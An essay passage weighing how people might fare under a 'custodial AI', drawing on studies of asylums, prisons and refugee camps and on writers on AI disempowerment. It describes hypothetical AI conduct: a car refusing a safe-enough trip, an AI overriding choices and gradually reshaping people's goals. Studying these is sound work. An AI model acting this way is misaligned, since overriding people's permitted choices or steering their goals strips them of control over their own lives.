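| Lost initiative | Disputed: illness, sedation, idleness, or other people deciding | Weak | Could remove |
| Indifference to the future | Long stays and shrinking prospects outside | Moderate for the link with length of stay; weak on the cause | Could remove for private plans |
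| Lost status | Stigma, and the loss of roles such as worker or parent | Moderate | Could remove the stigma; would keep the subordinate position |
| No right to leave | Law, locked doors, or nowhere else to go | Certain as a loss; almost untested as a cause of decline | Would keep |

The scenario excludes brutality and squalor only because it assumes the AI provides safety and comfort. Real inmates depended on other people's willingness to pay for decent conditions. In May 1982 an Irish health board's review found that mental hospital buildings were still deteriorating after repeated failures to reform them. *A 'forgettable minority'?* quotes the review's explanation that there were "few votes to be obtained behind the walls of mental institutions".

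Kulveit and colleagues fear something similar for whole populations. They point to states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Even the harshest governments have needed human guards and officials, who could refuse orders. A government that used machines in those jobs would not face that limit. People who had come to rely on a custodial AI and lost their self-direction might therefore lose their comfort later and have no way to object.

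Batch treatment is easier for an AI to avoid. Goffman blamed it on the effort to manage many people cheaply, whereas an AI could attend to each person separately. People could wear their own clothes, for example. *Dressing and Addressing the Mental Patient* cites a study in which nurses admitted that they looked at patients differently depending on whether the patients wore personal or institutional clothing. If everyone lived under the same AI, nobody could look down on a neighbor for doing so. But a person whose opinion never affects an important decision still has a low position in one sense, even if the AI speaks to him politely.

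An AI that keeps people safe could make them ask permission for small things again. Krook cites insurance data in which driverless Waymo cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. He then imagines a car that refuses to drive its owner to a best friend's birthday party on a wet Sunday night. The refusal is sensible if the only aim is to prevent accidents. Similar reasoning would justify stopping someone from climbing a mountain, eating badly or moving in with an unreliable boyfriend. How many routine choices people kept would depend on how much risk the AI let them take.

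The London patients gained domestic skills when they had meals to cook and buses to catch, so people who cook under a custodial AI should be able to stay good at it. They would get less practice at making the decisions the AI made for them. Krook describes a survey in which 319 office workers and other professionals gave 936 examples of using AI at work, and those who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically. However, people who think less about a task they have handed over may still be able to do it, and they may trust AI most with easy tasks.

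Losing a skill also does little harm if nobody needs it. Few people suffer because they can't shoe a horse. But people would need to judge whether a plan is sound if the AI failed or began to mistreat them, and by then they might be badly out of practice.

The causes of lost initiative are the hardest to establish. *Aging of severely mentally ill patients* compares Swedish patients first admitted before and after a reorganization of psychiatric care. Staff rated the earlier group as functioning worse and needing more support as they grew older. The researchers suggest that long hospital stays may partly explain this, because such stays can leave patients apathetic and unable to make long-term plans. But the two groups entered care in different periods, so their treatment and illnesses may have differed too. Most prisoners seem to keep their initiative through several years without self-direction,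 so there is reason to doubt that a custodial AI would destroy it quickly.

Someone may also be indifferent to the future because he can do little about it. A man with no influence over where he will live in ten years gains little by thinking about it. An AI could still leave him projects of his own, such as planning a garden or finishing a novel.

### Would absorbing activities be enough?

An AI could easily fill people's days. It could teach each person the piano at the right pace, invent games that never became dull and organize a football league. Whether this would cure the harm of idleness depends on what idle patients lacked. If they lacked stimulation, the AI could supply as much as they wanted. But if the harm came from having nothing that depended on them, they might still feel useless after playing excellent games all day.

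Wing and Brown's study cannot separate these explanations. Many of the busiest women worked in places like the hospital laundry, which gave them something to do but also produced clean sheets that other people needed. The nursing home experiment in Connecticut has the same problem, because a plant gives its owner both something to do and something to keep alive.

The Illinois trial of the token economy comes a little closer. Patients on the token ward did better than equally busy patients in the milieu program, so being busy was not the whole explanation. The token ward connected a patient's efforts to results he could see, but it did not make other people depend on him. An AI could make the same connection with a well-designed game.

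Refugees in long-term camps are another useful comparison, because most are neither severely mentally ill nor convicted of anything. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, studied Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who cannot legally take formal jobs and have limited freedom to travel for informal ones. The researchers randomly assigned 745 men and women aged 18 to 45 to three groups. One group was offered paid survey work, another got cash without work, and the third was a control group.

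Hussam and colleagues found that work improved people's psychological and social wellbeing more than cash alone, though mainly among men. Cash alone did not improve it, even though the weekly payment was more than twice recipients' initial savings. In the work group, 66 percent of people were willing to work without pay.

This is good evidence that money does not replace work. It is weaker evidence that people need others to depend on them, because the job also gave the refugees a routine and a reason to talk to people. Those willing to work for free may have enjoyed the outing or hoped it would lead to another paid job. The weak effect among women also makes it risky to infer a general human need from the result.

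Material help alone can improve wellbeing in other circumstances. In *Cash-like vouchers improve psychological well-being of vulnerable and displaced persons*, Quattrochi, Bisimwa and colleagues (2022) ran a randomized experiment with 976 households in 25 villages in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, where armed conflict had driven people from their homes. Vouchers that people could spend much like cash improved their psychological wellbeing. Money may help most when people still lack basic goods. A custodial AI would already have supplied those, so more goods would probably do little for someone who felt useless.

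Researchers could test the two explanations by paying two groups to do the same survey. They would tell one group that a clinic needed the answers to decide where to send its nurses, and the other that the clinic already had the answers. Both statements would be true, and the work, company and pay would be the same for both groups. If the second group fared as well as the first, stimulation would probably be enough.

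If usefulness does matter, the AI would have a problem, because it could do nearly every useful job better than people could. It could leave some jobs undone so that people had to do them, but they might feel foolish once they realized it was holding back. Still, people can need one another in ways that have little to do with skill. A choir needs its altos even if a machine sings better, and a boy may want his father to watch him swim. An AI that protected such ties could prevent much of this harm, while one that gave everyone a perfect artificial friend might make it worse. Neither AI could make people necessary to the decisions it had taken over.

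### Where the analogy is weakest

A custodial AI might cover the whole world, leaving no outside to return to or compare with. Some of the pain of confinement should then be milder. The AI could not use the prospect of going home to manage people, as Goffman thought institutions did, and nobody could see freer people living nearby, as the prisoners on the Norwegian island could.

But if people had no life outside the AI's care, the harm would also be harder to discover and repair. Many of the Cane Hill patients decided they preferred life outside the hospital only after they had left, and researchers learned what the wards had done to patients' domestic skills partly by watching the patients live elsewhere. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only when people no longer have a realistic way to regain their influence. A hospital patient could at least hope that a court,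 a journalist or a new superintendent would intervene.

Individual treatment should prevent most of the harms Goffman blamed on managing people in bulk, but it can cause others. The English prisoners who complained of "tightness" objected to individual attention because psychologists studied their attitudes and rewarded the right ones. An AI could know each person far better than a prison psychologist does. In a simple computer simulation, Mitelut and colleagues found that an AI could drastically change people's goals even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. The simulation leaves out most of what makes real people resist change, but it shows how small, steady nudges in one direction can add up, and people living under an AI for decades would receive many of them.

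Most of the people in asylums were ill, and prisoners had committed crimes or were awaiting trial. According to Chow and Priebe, Wing and Brown thought institutional damage was made worse by the social pressures of the institution, the length of time a person spent under them, and how vulnerable the person already was. Healthy people are less vulnerable, so they should be harmed less. According to *Is Democracy Therapeutic?*, Italian critics of the asylum argued that asylums could treat people as they did only because the patients were already poor, oppressed and without political rights. People who start out healthy, educated and well connected might resist a custodial AI more effectively.

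People under such an AI would also gain less than some patients do from giving up control. A person in the middle of a psychotic episode may be much better off if someone else decides for a while, but a healthy adult who manages her own affairs well enough gains less from a guardian. Krook's scenario assumes an AI so much cleverer than people that everyone is in the patient's position relative to it. Even then, the healthy adult would be losing a competence that some patients had already lost.

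The effect on people born under a custodial AI is the hardest to predict. They would have no earlier life to lose, which is why Goffman hesitated over orphanages. They might therefore not feel the shock of new patients and prisoners. Kulveit and colleagues note that many past cultures would have found the modern Western emphasis on individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible, so later generations might not miss that freedom.

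People born under a custodial AI might be less unhappy than the first generation but also less able to manage without it. They would spend their entire lives under the arrangement, and Wing and Brown thought that longer exposure made the damage worse. Haney likewise expects prison to create the most dependence in those who enter young. The satisfaction of people born under the AI would be weak evidence of whether they could have had better lives, because they would never have tried anything else.

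### Is it bad to lose control if you don't mind?

Many philosophers think losing control can be bad for someone even if it doesn't make them miserable, apathetic or incapable, which are the harms considered so far. Others value autonomy only as a means to wellbeing.

People who see autonomy as a means can still value it highly. They usually know more about what they enjoy than officials do, they learn from their mistakes, and being able to leave protects them if conditions get worse. But an AI might know their tastes better than they do and prevent the mistakes altogether. If it were also certain to stay kind, this view would give them little reason to object. Mitelut and colleagues concede that an AI that chose people's goals for them might be safer and better for their wellbeing than one that pursued the goals they chose themselves.

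Mitelut and colleagues also discuss the objection that living things have always traded freedom for security. Single cells gave up their independence to form larger organisms, and city dwellers accept rules that a hermit doesn't need. They ask in response who has the right to make this trade for everyone, and whether handing over nearly all control to an AI could ever be completely safe. The second question is still about autonomy as a protection, so it would matter much less if people could be sure the AI was safe.

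Krook takes the other view, that losing autonomy is a harm in itself. He starts by assuming that no reward can make up for that loss, and supports this with the example of the "happy slave". Defenders of slavery in the American South claimed that the people they enslaved were content, and Northerners often remarked on how happy enslaved people looked as they worked and sang in the fields. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy.

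This is a good warning about judging contentment from the outside, and it applies to any survey of people who depend on whoever is asking the questions. But it does not show that autonomy matters to people who really are content, because Douglass was saying that the singers were not. Krook's other main example, the singer Britney Spears, does not show this either, because she too was suffering under someone else's control. She told a court in 2021 that she wanted her life back after thirteen years under a conservatorship.

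A better test is someone who does not suffer. Suppose a long-stay patient is happy in the hospital gardens. A cousin writes to offer him a room and a job, but the superintendent burns the letter because he sincerely believes the patient will be happier staying. The superintendent is right, and the patient never finds out about the offer. Many people would still think the superintendent had wronged the patient by making the patient's decision for him.

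Someone who cares only about wellbeing can reply that we distrust the superintendent because real superintendents are often mistaken, and that our reaction is a useful habit we apply to an unrealistic case. That explains part of the reaction but may not explain all of it. The disagreement is hard to settle because both sides can agree on every fact about the patient's life.

Mitelut and colleagues define a person's agency as the sum of the values of all the worthwhile goals open to her, *F* = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + …, where each value depends on how much the goal would contribute to her long-term wellbeing and how able she is to achieve it. They worry that a large gain in one goal's value could seem to justify losing the other goals, so they multiply any value that has fallen by a penalty factor.

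For example, a woman has three goals worth 4 each, for a total of 12. An AI raises one to 9 and cuts the others to 2 each, so the unpenalized total rises to 13. If the penalty factor is one half, the two reduced goals count for only 1 each and the total falls to 11, which makes the change a loss. But the rule fails in the most extreme case. If the AI raises one goal to 13 and abolishes the other two, the penalty has no effect because half of 0 is 0. The total is 13, so the change appears to benefit her. A formula meant to protect people's options would need a separate penalty for removing one completely.

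Krook's claim that nothing can compensate for lost autonomy also seems too strong. Monks and soldiers give up much of their autonomy for things they value more, and one forensic patient thought confinement had saved his life. More plausibly, autonomy is one important part of a good life, which people can reasonably trade for other parts. On that view, a custodial AI harms even its contented residents, but a life under it could still be better than a free life of hunger and violence.

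*Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* suggests that people might have a free and reversible choice to enter a virtual world that met all their needs. Both views favor making the choice reversible, because someone who values autonomy as a means would want people to be able to correct mistakes, and someone who values it for itself would want them to keep control over where they live. The offer would have to include a decent life outside and enough practice at living it, since Samuel's right to leave was worth much less after 25 years. An AI that kept such an offer open would no longer be fully custodial.
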